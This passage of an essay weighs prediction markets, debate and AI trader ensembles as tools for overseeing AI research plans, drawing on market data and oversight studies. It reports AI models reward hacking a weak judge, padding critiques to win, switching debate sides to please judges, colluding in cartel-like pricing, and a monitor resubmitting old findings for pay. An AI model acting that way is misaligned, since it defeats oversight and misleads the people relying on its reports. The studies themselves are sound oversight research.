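More trading may help with remote questions. An analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026) found that higher volume was associated with greater accuracy on Kalshi and Polymarket, but only in markets that lasted at least 90 days. Page and Clemen had found no significant effect of volume in Intrade's markets. Obscure questions may never attract enough traders. Kalshi's early markets on COVID-19 averaged $8,000 each, and a week before the Omicron variant hit, the price in one of them implied a 3 percent chance that German cases would pass 35,000, which they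 did.

All these calculations need outcomes, so they leave out contracts that never resolved. In Le's data, 98.6 percent of the Kalshi contracts past their closing date had a definite answer. The results therefore can't show whether prices of claims like "the plan is safe in the long run" have the same bias.

### High accuracy and missed events

Polymarket reports that its prices were on the correct side of 50 cents in 90.4 percent of markets a month before resolution. But 74 percent of its yes-or-no markets resolve NO, so someone who always predicted NO would be right that often without knowing anything. In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) therefore asked how often prices anticipated the events that did happen.

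Prices were at 50 cents or more for only 56 percent of 208 unscheduled events in geopolitical conflicts one day before the first news report of each. For 51 central-bank decisions, whose dates everyone knew in advance, prices were right every time.

Many of the misses concerned timing. On 21 February 2026, a week before the United States struck Iran, a contract on a strike by 28 February cost 20 cents, one by 31 March 63 cents, and one by 31 December 75 cents. Traders thought a strike was likely that year, but gave only a 27 percent chance (0.20/0.75) that, if it came, it would come within the week. Fan and colleagues analysed 282 sets of contracts on the same event with different deadlines, and found that only about an eighth of the information in prices concerned when the event would happen, while the rest concerned whether it would.

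Twenty cents may have been a sensible price a week before the strike, since governments keep their plans for attacks secret. But the result matters to anyone who wants a warning, because a market on whether an AI system will cause serious harm this month could trade near zero every month, be right almost every time, and give no notice before the month when the harm came.

### What waiting costs

Bettors also tend to overpay for unlikely outcomes. Researchers first documented this long-shot bias at racetracks, where bets settle within minutes. The bias and the cost of tying up money both push prices towards 50 cents, so they are easy to confuse.

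A calculation helps separate them. Suppose a political contract has an 81 percent chance of paying out in 60 days. At 4 percent interest, the wait lowers its value by only half a cent, yet Le's figures imply that such a contract trades at about 70 cents. Lost interest alone would cause that gap only if settlement were almost four years away.

Traders may want much more than a savings rate, however. Page and Clemen tested a simple strategy of buying contracts priced above 50 cents and selling those priced below. It earned an average of 9.55 percent per trade, before allowing for the wait until payout. Only traders who discounted future money at about 25 percent a year would have found this return unattractive. Page and Clemen suggest that some gamblers do discount at that rate, because they can't bet their money repeatedly while it is tied up in a one-year contract.

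The discount for waiting is easiest to see in contracts whose outcome is hardly in doubt. Gebele and Matthes looked at Polymarket contracts priced at 90 cents or more. The gap between the share that paid out and the average price grew by 1.7 percentage points for every additional 100 days until settlement. If traders want a return of about 3 percent a year, that would explain 48 percent of this pattern, and a return of almost 7 percent would explain 88 percent. These estimates probably overstate the effect of waiting, because some of the gap may reflect real doubt about the outcome and the sample excludes markets that looked nearly certain and then sharply reversed.

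Even so, the cost of waiting accounts for little of the forecasting error. In the broader sample, the average squared error was 0.032 in the last month before resolution and 0.107 more than 180 days before it. Correcting long-dated prices for the wait reduced their error by less than 1 percent. Most of the long-range error comes from uncertainty about the future, which no payment rule can remove.

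### What exchanges now pay on open positions

Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025. According to Maresca, Kalshi paid 3.25 percent and Polymarket 4 percent in February 2026. Polymarket pays only on selected long-dated markets. *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025) explains that the exchange samples the value of each position every hour, pays daily, and funds the payments from its own treasury.

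According to the same paper, a trader in 2025 who is 80 percent confident that JD Vance will win the 2028 presidential election should pay less than 64 cents for YES if she earns no interest on it (68 cents with compound interest).

Interest on a position's current value doesn't fully replace the interest a trader could have earned in a savings account. In Maresca's example, a trader pays $500 for 1,000 shares and the price immediately halves. She now earns interest on $250, but could have earned it on $500 by leaving the money in savings.

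It is too early to say whether these payments have made long-dated prices more accurate. When Maresca wrote, no market longer than about a year and a half could have opened and resolved under the new rules, which is one reason for testing the rules with simulated traders. Gebele and Matthes find that near-certain contracts trade closer to a dollar on Kalshi than similar contracts do on Polymarket. Interest should have this effect, but the two exchanges also differ in their users, fees and questions. Intrade, an older exchange, paid interest on balances above $20,000, but its long-dated prices were still biased.

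Gebele and Matthes also describe a possible side effect, though they do not yet see it clearly in the data. A trader who holds both YES and NO in an eligible market can collect 4 percent without taking a view on the question, so she may demand a higher return before buying in markets that pay no interest. That would make prices in those markets worse.

### Betting against the return of Jesus

In 2025 Polymarket ran a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. NO traded at around 96 cents for months. At that price, NO shares would earn 4.2 percent at settlement, about as much as a savings account pays in a year. Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) reports that people bet about $3.3 million on the question.

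This explains why NO buyers did not push YES to zero, but not why anyone bought YES. *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?*, a forum post about the contract, suggests that some buyers were betting on other traders' need for cash. A commenter gives the example of a trader who has paid 97 cents for NO. In November she sees a contract on the New York mayoral election at 70 cents and thinks it is worth 85. To free her money, she sells her NO share for 95 cents. Someone who bought YES at 3 cents can now sell it at 5.

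Such a buyer doesn't need to think Jesus will return. The share would be worth nothing to him if he had to hold it forever, so the whole price is a speculative premium of the kind Harrison and Kreps describe, except that it comes from traders' differing needs for cash rather than their differing beliefs.

Commenters offered other explanations. Polymarket rewards traders who keep orders open near the current price, and when that price is below 10 cents, they must have orders on both sides to qualify. This gives them a reason to bid for YES even if they are certain of NO. Some buyers may have feared a wrong ruling, enjoyed the joke, or sincerely believed the claim. We can't tell from the price how much each motive contributed. One commenter proposed comparing the price with that of a contract on whether 2 + 2 = 5 with the same closing date. Any difference between the two would come from the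 religious claim.

The 2026 contract shows how easily other bets can move such a price. YES traded at about 2.5 cents in early February. Polymarket then opened a second market on whether that price would be above 5 cents during a particular hour on 17 February. *When Derivatives Distort The Odds On Polymarket, Fake News Follows* (Edelstein, 2026) reports that traders bought YES in the first market to win in the second, and that the price reached 4.7 cents on 10 February. The economist Rajiv Sethi commented that the movement had nothing to do with combining information, since most traders knew the true chance was zero. The price never reached 5 cents, and the second market resolved NO after more than $665,000 in trades.

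With YES at 2.5 cents in February, a NO buyer would have earned 2.9 percent a year, and at 4.7 cents, 5.6 percent. If traders want 5 percent, they won't buy NO until YES rises above about 4.2 cents, so little held the price down for most of its climb. By 3 May YES was back at 2 cents, where NO would return 3.1 percent a year. Orrery's *Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?* (2026), a page that tracks the contract, put total trading at $61.0 million. Even that much trading had not removed the gap between the price and an answer that almost everyone knew.

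The gap was small because the contract would close within a year. Without a closing date, the price band would have covered nearly the whole range from zero to a dollar.

### When traders dispute the answer

A closing date helps only if the exchange can determine what happened. On Kalshi, a staff member decides. On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome, which stands unless somebody challenges it within two hours. Repeated challenges lead to a vote among people who own the cryptocurrency UMA. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that people dispute only about 1.5 percent of proposals and a vote takes two to four days.

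Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their UMA, so each voter does best to vote as they expect the majority to. The truth is usually the easiest answer to coordinate on. But *SoK* (2025), a survey of such exchanges, notes that voters may be afraid to support the true answer if large holders have visibly backed another. The five largest UMA accounts controlled 45.6 percent of the votes, and the largest 13 controlled more than 65 percent, enough to carry a decision. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) also warns that a few holders could sway outcomes if others don't take part.

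The column *Mantic Monday* describes a 2025 market in which traders bet more than $100 million on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. He appeared in a jacket that most news organisations at first declined to call a suit, and the voters who decided the market's outcome ruled NO. Over the following months he wore similar clothes and journalists began to use the word. The voters changed sides several times before settling on NO. By then nobody doubted what Zelensky had worn, and traders were forecasting which precedent the voters would follow.

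In another market, traders bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States. In February 2025 the voters decided that an apparent agreement did not count. In March a group of YES holders flooded the voting system with requests to reverse that decision while Polymarket's staff were away. Two minutes before the deadline, an employee announced that the answer should be NO. Voters normally follow such advice, but this time they had no time to switch their votes. Polymarket then changed its recommendation to match the vote, and the market resolved YES.

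A third dispute concerned the evidence. Traders were betting on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, and the rules relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War, a research group. Hours before the deadline, the map showed a Russian advance that hadn't happened. The market resolved YES, and traders who had correctly judged the fighting lost their money. The advance then disappeared from the map, and the institute said that nobody had approved adding it.

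*Mantic Monday* calls the mineral deal the only real breakdown of the voting system, and notes that Polymarket resolves about a thousand markets a month. Fan and colleagues offer some support for that view. The answers they worked out from news reports matched Polymarket's rulings for 98 percent of the contracts on their 208 events. But they had chosen events that a single report could settle, and had dropped some whose dates conflicted with the market. A ruling on whether a research plan is "safe" would be more like the argument over the suit. The market price would forecast what the voters would accept as safe, and large holders could bet on the question before voting on it.

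### Claims that researchers rarely test

Scientific findings are a closer parallel to oversight, because most never face a direct test. In 2015 Anna Dreber and colleagues reported on markets in which psychologists bet on whether new experiments would reproduce 41 published results. The final prices were on the correct side of 50 cents for 71 percent of them. Michael Gordon and colleagues later pooled 103 replications from four such projects and found that prices predicted the result correctly 73 percent of the time, which is clearly better than guessing, since about half of the studies had replicated.

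In those projects, researchers planned to test every study in the market. SCORE, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, was closer to AI oversight because its forecasters assessed some 3,000 claims from the social and behavioural sciences, and researchers could retest only a small fraction of them. A small chance of a test can be enough to keep forecasters honest, as with random audits, and Lehmann gives replication as an example.

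Replication markets also rely on a proxy. A replication shows whether a similar experiment gives a similar result, but the two experiments can share a flaw. A laboratory could use such a market to forecast which of its safety tests would give the same result when another team repeated them, though it would learn less about whether those tests measure safety.

### Forecasts for the year 2100

Forecasting tournaments have covered much more distant events than exchanges do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants estimated the chances of various catastrophes by 2100, discussed them in teams over several months, and could earn money for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. The organisers used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions because these would take too long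 to resolve.

Discussion did little to bring the groups together. At the end, the median expert gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1 percent. On extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. In a later project run by the institute, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks examining why they disagreed. The worried group's median estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

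The tournaments at least leave these disagreements visible, whereas a market would have reduced each one to a single price, weighted by the money behind each view. They also show that informed people who want to be accurate can argue for months and still disagree. This is a problem for any method that expects opinions on an open question to converge once everyone has heard the arguments.

In 2025 the institute reported that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate on the shorter-range questions from the same tournament that had resolved. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance of this happening by 2025, while experts had given 8.6 percent. Participants who did better on the short-range questions did not hold systematically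 different views about extinction, so their track records gave no reason to prefer the 3 percent estimate to the 0.38 percent one.

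## Whether AI debaters and traders add independent information

A third point in dispute is whether AI participants add anything to what the best of them already knows. The forecasters in those tournaments had different training and evidence. A laboratory could fill a market with thousands of AI traders at little cost, but many would be copies of one model or trained on much the same text. An ensemble combines information only if its members know different things and don't coordinate to withhold what they know.

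### Ten traders and one mistake

Suppose ten AI traders judge whether the laboratory's research plan is safe, and each is right 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 90 percent of the time, counting a five-five split as a coin toss. That falls to 70 percent if they all make the same errors, because nine of the ten traders then add no information.

The difference is larger when all ten agree. If the odds start even, each independent verdict of "safe" multiplies them by 0.7/0.3, so ten verdicts raise the odds that the plan is safe to about 4,800 to 1. If the ten share all their errors, their verdicts give no more information than one, and the chance that the plan is safe is 70 percent.

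Even a little sharing causes most of this damage. Suppose the ten traders judge independently on 90 percent of questions but all follow the same cue on the other 10 percent, and that cue is right 70 percent of the time. The majority is still right 88 percent of the time, so an overseer who checked only the majority's record would hardly notice the sharing. But a unanimous verdict is now right just 76 percent of the time, because ten independent traders rarely all agree, and most unanimous verdicts therefore come from the questions on which they followed the same cue.

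### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. They did so 42 percent of the time in one set of test results, covering 349 models, and 60 percent of the time in another, covering 71. Both rates were at least about double their baselines. For two closely related models from Meta, the rate was 97 percent. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so replacing weak traders with strong ones could make each trader more accurate while making the group less independent.

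Voting can do worse than using the best model when models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on Colombian law and found that those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, against 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer 98.4 percent of the time, but the vote couldn't show which one. On open questions, an overseer would also lack the answer key needed to find out which model is best.

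Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since a multiple-choice test may include a wrong option that every model tends to choose. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore calculates how many errors a pair of models should share, given how often each model is wrong and how often other models' wrong answers to the same question match. Shared errors above that number are specific to the pair. An operator could reduce these by choosing less closely related models, but this wouldn't help with mistakes that every model tends to make.

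### What a critic adds

A debater that knows nothing its opponent doesn't can still be useful if it looks for flaws the opponent has a reason to hide. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) recount that experiments had shown by 2024 that debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but much less reliably when the judge could see everything.

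Their own experiments belong to the harder kind. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a second copy of that model criticised or endorsed it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The baseline was consultancy, in which only the proposer argues. Adding the critic raised the judge's score in three of five pairings of debater and judge, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, and made no difference in the other two.

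The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. One of the judges that didn't benefit did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. On the coding problems, adding a second consultant that argued for its own solution did not raise performance to the level of debate. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the second consultant added advocacy but no independent check.

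Debate has also helped human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 507 people and several AI models judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
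|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 claims | 63.2 | 70.1 |
| People, science and technology | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2, science and technology | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, science and technology | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, science and technology | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B, science and technology | 72.3 | 47.5 |

The changes for Gemini and Claude could be due to chance. Consultancy did not help people in either study. In the second study, about half of the participants held a false belief about the topic, which is why they began below 50 percent. They improved a good deal, but only to 57.6 percent, which is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers.

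The same study tested whether more judges would help. When people read a debate and then voted in groups, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1 to 62.5 percent. Discussing the debate added nothing. For AI judges, increasing the panel from three to seven made no significant difference, but its composition mattered. The researchers had instructed some judges to start with true beliefs and others with false ones. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven judges drawn from five models from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. It lowered the accuracy of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 from 50.9 to 48.1 percent, though that drop could be chance.

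Part of the reason is that judges in panels of seven copies abandoned correct minority views more often than wrong ones, 16.5 percent of the time compared with 8.6 percent. In the mixed panels, judges abandoned correct minority views 11.1 percent of the time and wrong ones 27.8 percent of the time. The mixed judges also had different personas, so the difference in models may not fully explain the improvement.

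A second model can be more useful without competing against the first. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two strong models work together to resolve questions on which they disagreed. This beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions. Weak judges gained most from cooperation, while debate worked better for stronger ones. In one case, the judge did best by reading both models' answers and reasoning with no interaction, so every debate experiment should include this baseline.

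These studies used debate to inform a judge, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used it to train a model in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The model solved mathematics problems and earned rewards when a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its solutions. Without a critic, it soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When the same model also learned to play the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with debate, 72.6 percent without it, and 77.3 percent with training on the true answers.

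Since one model played both parts, the critic had no information that the solver lacked. The improvement came from rewarding the model for finding errors. This is encouraging for a laboratory with only one leading model, but such a critic can't point out a flaw that the model can't recognise. Kenton and colleagues also had to limit critiques to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length.

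### Debates with no agreed answer

These experiments all used questions with known answers. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) instead had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinions. They could not measure the judge's accuracy, so they examined how the models chose and defended their positions.

Before each debate, researchers found out which side the model favoured, described a judge who would probably favour the other side, and let the model choose what to argue. The models often switched to the side they expected the judge to like, but rarely switched when they knew nothing about the judge. They were also more persuasive when they argued for the position they had originally favoured, which gives some support to the hope that honest debaters have an advantage. But when another AI model compared single arguments without knowing which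 side the writer favoured, it rated the arguments against the writer's view as clearer and more relevant.

The actual judge, which had no assigned personality, chose the same side of a dilemma about 85 percent of the time, whichever models were debating. Carro and colleagues suspect that its prior beliefs strongly influenced its decisions. Some dilemmas may have a stronger side, so the consistency does not prove bias. But an overseer could easily mistake it for evidence that debate had found the right answer, when the judge might have given the same verdict without hearing any arguments.

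### Markets between copies of one model

In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) ran market-making experiments in which two copies of the same model played Hubinger's predictor and persuader. Each experiment continued until the last three predictions were within 0.20 of one another, or until the predictor had made ten. Under this rule, a market could "settle" with predictions of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60, which fall on both sides of 0.5.

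Gho and colleagues tested 16 models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families on five sets of questions, covering common misconceptions, general knowledge, everyday dilemmas, justice and basic moral intuitions. On average, the Qwen models gained 6 to 10 percentage points in accuracy over their first answers on each set, while most of the gains for the other two families were under 3 points. Individual results ranged from a 20-point gain for one Qwen model on justice to a 3.5-point loss for a Llama model on moral intuitions. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set.

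Market making was up to 8 percent more accurate than debate in the same study. But the model's first answer is a weak baseline, because the market gave the model up to nine more chances to think. A fairer comparison would have taken the most common of ten answers, or let the model reconsider without a trader. The study shows that some models can improve their answers through this exchange, but it can't show that the market was responsible. Every question, even the moral ones, also had a known answer, and both copies of the model had the same evidence.

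### Clues divided among three traders

Galanis (2026) gave AI traders different evidence in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*. Three traders took turns trading on whether a company's profits would pass a target, in a market that used Hanson's pricing rule. Three yes-or-no facts, such as whether sales in a certain country had passed a million, together always settled the question, so a perfect market would have ended at a price of 0 or 1.

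Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models, and another 576 in April with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The markets had four levels of difficulty.

| Level | When YES pays | What each trader knows | Median price of the correct share, January | Markets within 10 cents of the answer, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two facts are "yes" (all three are) | One fact | About 1.00 | 81% |
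| Medium | All three are "yes" (one is not) | One fact | About 1.00 | 100% |
| Hard | All three are "yes" (and they are) | One fact | 0.73 | 51% |
| Very hard | Exactly two are "yes" (all three are) | Two facts | 0.50 | 17% |

At the hard level, the first trader knows that one fact is "yes" and should set the price at 0.25, the chance that the other two are also "yes". The second trader works out from this price what the first one knew and should raise it to 0.50. The third can then raise it to 1.

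The very hard level requires reasoning about trades that didn't happen. Each trader knows every fact except its own. The first sees two yeses, so YES pays only if its own fact is "no", and the price should be 0.50. The others can infer from this price that the first trader did not see two noes. If the third trader's fact were "no", the second trader would know that its own fact must be "yes". That would make exactly two yeses, so the second trader would push the price to 1. It leaves the price at 0.50 instead, so the third trader can infer that its own fact is "yes" and the YES share is worthless.

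The April models made far fewer large errors. At the very hard level, 10 percent of their markets ended within 10 cents of the wrong answer, compared with 30 percent in January. But 66 percent ended near 50 cents, up from 38 percent, and the share that reached the right answer did not rise. Newer models may exceed this limit, but people in comparable experiments also struggle with more than about two steps of such reasoning.

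The traders could have solved every market by sharing what they knew. But allowing public comments, trading for longer, and giving traders advice based on earlier markets did not improve accuracy. Mixing models of different ability helped only in the worst-performing markets. So traders need different information, but they must also be able to infer it from one another's trades. A price of 0.50 on the laboratory's plan could mean that nobody knows whether it is safe, or that the traders collectively have enough information to tell but haven't combined it.

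### When traders hold back

Traders in an oversight market might also keep information out of the price by coordinating to bet less. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) studies a market in which two traders know what an asset is worth. Betting heavily wins a trader a larger share of the profit but moves the price towards the true value, which leaves less profit to share. In a cartel that maximised their joint profit, each would bet about a quarter less than if they competed.

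Low bets and high profits don't prove that a cartel exists. Economists expect a cartel to last only if its members punish anyone who cheats. Tran and Yu therefore copied running markets, forced one trader in each copy to bet more heavily, and compared how its rival behaved in the copy and in the original. None of the language models that traded without special training or instructions punished the cheating. One small model trained against copies of itself earned as much as a cartel would, but it ignored its rival and traded the same way when it was alone.

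A separate game in which two firms set prices gave more evidence of coordination. Small models trained against a rival that kept undercutting them learned to match its price cuts. When Tran and Yu paired these models with copies of themselves, the matching made a 10 percent price cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs. Of the models with no training in the game and no instructions to punish price cuts, only GPT-5.2 punished them, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions.

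Tran and Yu caution that these results don't rule out collusion among AI traders. They trained only small models, tested GPT-5.2 only in the pricing game, and did not test leading models from other developers. Traders also had little opportunity to negotiate. But the results do show that copies with the same habit can produce the same profits as a conspiracy. Blocking messages between traders wouldn't change that habit, and reading their messages could be misleading. GPT-5.2 wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its responses, while several other models wrote about them but never retaliated.

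### Whether to design the market or the traders

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Market Is the Reward* that if traders learn from what a market pays them, changing the payments may work better than choosing better traders. They want designers to choose the trading rules, market maker, evidence payments and resolution method together, accounting for how people and AI traders will respond. They would also count agreement among copies of one agent as a single source.

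They tested the idea in simulated markets on when datasets would be released. Tuning these functions together instead of separately raised the market's overall score from 2.62 to 4.69 on the same budget and helped in 37 of 40 simulated worlds. How the market paid for evidence made a particularly clear difference. When it paid an AI monitor for each report instead of for new evidence, the monitor resubmitted old findings, and wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per world.

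The simulation also gives some reason for caution. Chen and colleagues had expected the gain to come from tuning the monitoring and the review of outcomes together. Instead, it came from a rule that filled orders in batches at a single price, which helped only when some traders were slow. In six worlds with Claude models as traders, batch trading still raised the score but no longer protected the slow traders.

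Chen and colleagues discuss three simpler alternatives that critics could favor. The first is to test and certify the agents and leave the market's rules alone. The second is to keep the rules fixed because people can understand and audit them, whereas a learned rule may be opaque or open to manipulation. The third is to replace the market with averaging or discussion to combine the models' answers. Chen and colleagues accept that this may be better when cooperative participants can supply their judgments with little effort, and they have not yet compared their markets with such a method.

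For the research plan, the third alternative is a serious rival to a market. A laboratory that runs all the traders can ask each one for a probability and average the answers. Without resolution, a market loses its main advantage over an average, since no money moves to the traders who prove right. A market would be easier to justify if the traders had to pay for their own investigations, or if the laboratory suspected that some would hide evidence when asked directly. The laboratory would then need to pay for evidence in a way that doesn't depend on resolution.

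### A test with hidden answers

Researchers could test oversight markets on questions that appear open to everyone taking part. Kenton and colleagues did something similar when they kept the true answers out of debate training and used them only to measure its results.

1. Researchers collect questions whose answers they know but the models can't have seen, such as whether a modified AI system contains a planted fault.
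2. In some markets, each trader gets different evidence. In others, they all get the same evidence, or one misleading audit that everyone can see. Some markets contain copies of one model and others a mixture.
3. The same questions go to a self-resolving market, a debate, a simple average of separate answers, and a single strong model that answers several times and votes. All have the same computing budget, and nobody's reward depends on the hidden answers. An ordinary market that pays on the true answers provides a comparison.
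4. The researchers then check whether each price or verdict settled, whether it was right, and how close it came to the best estimate from all the evidence combined.

The test would need about 1,250 questions per method to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 70 and 75 percent accuracy, if the methods answered different questions. Giving every method the same questions should reduce that number.

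Even a good result would leave much untested. Traders that suspect a hidden answer key may behave more honestly than they would on a question they know will stay open. A short experiment can't reproduce ten years of waiting for a payout, or the pressure from a laboratory that wants its plan approved. It also can't test value judgments, because they have no answer key. Researchers can only plant faults they have thought of. If they and the models share a mistaken idea of what makes an AI system safe, the answer key will contain the same mistake, and a market that repeats it will be scored as correct.
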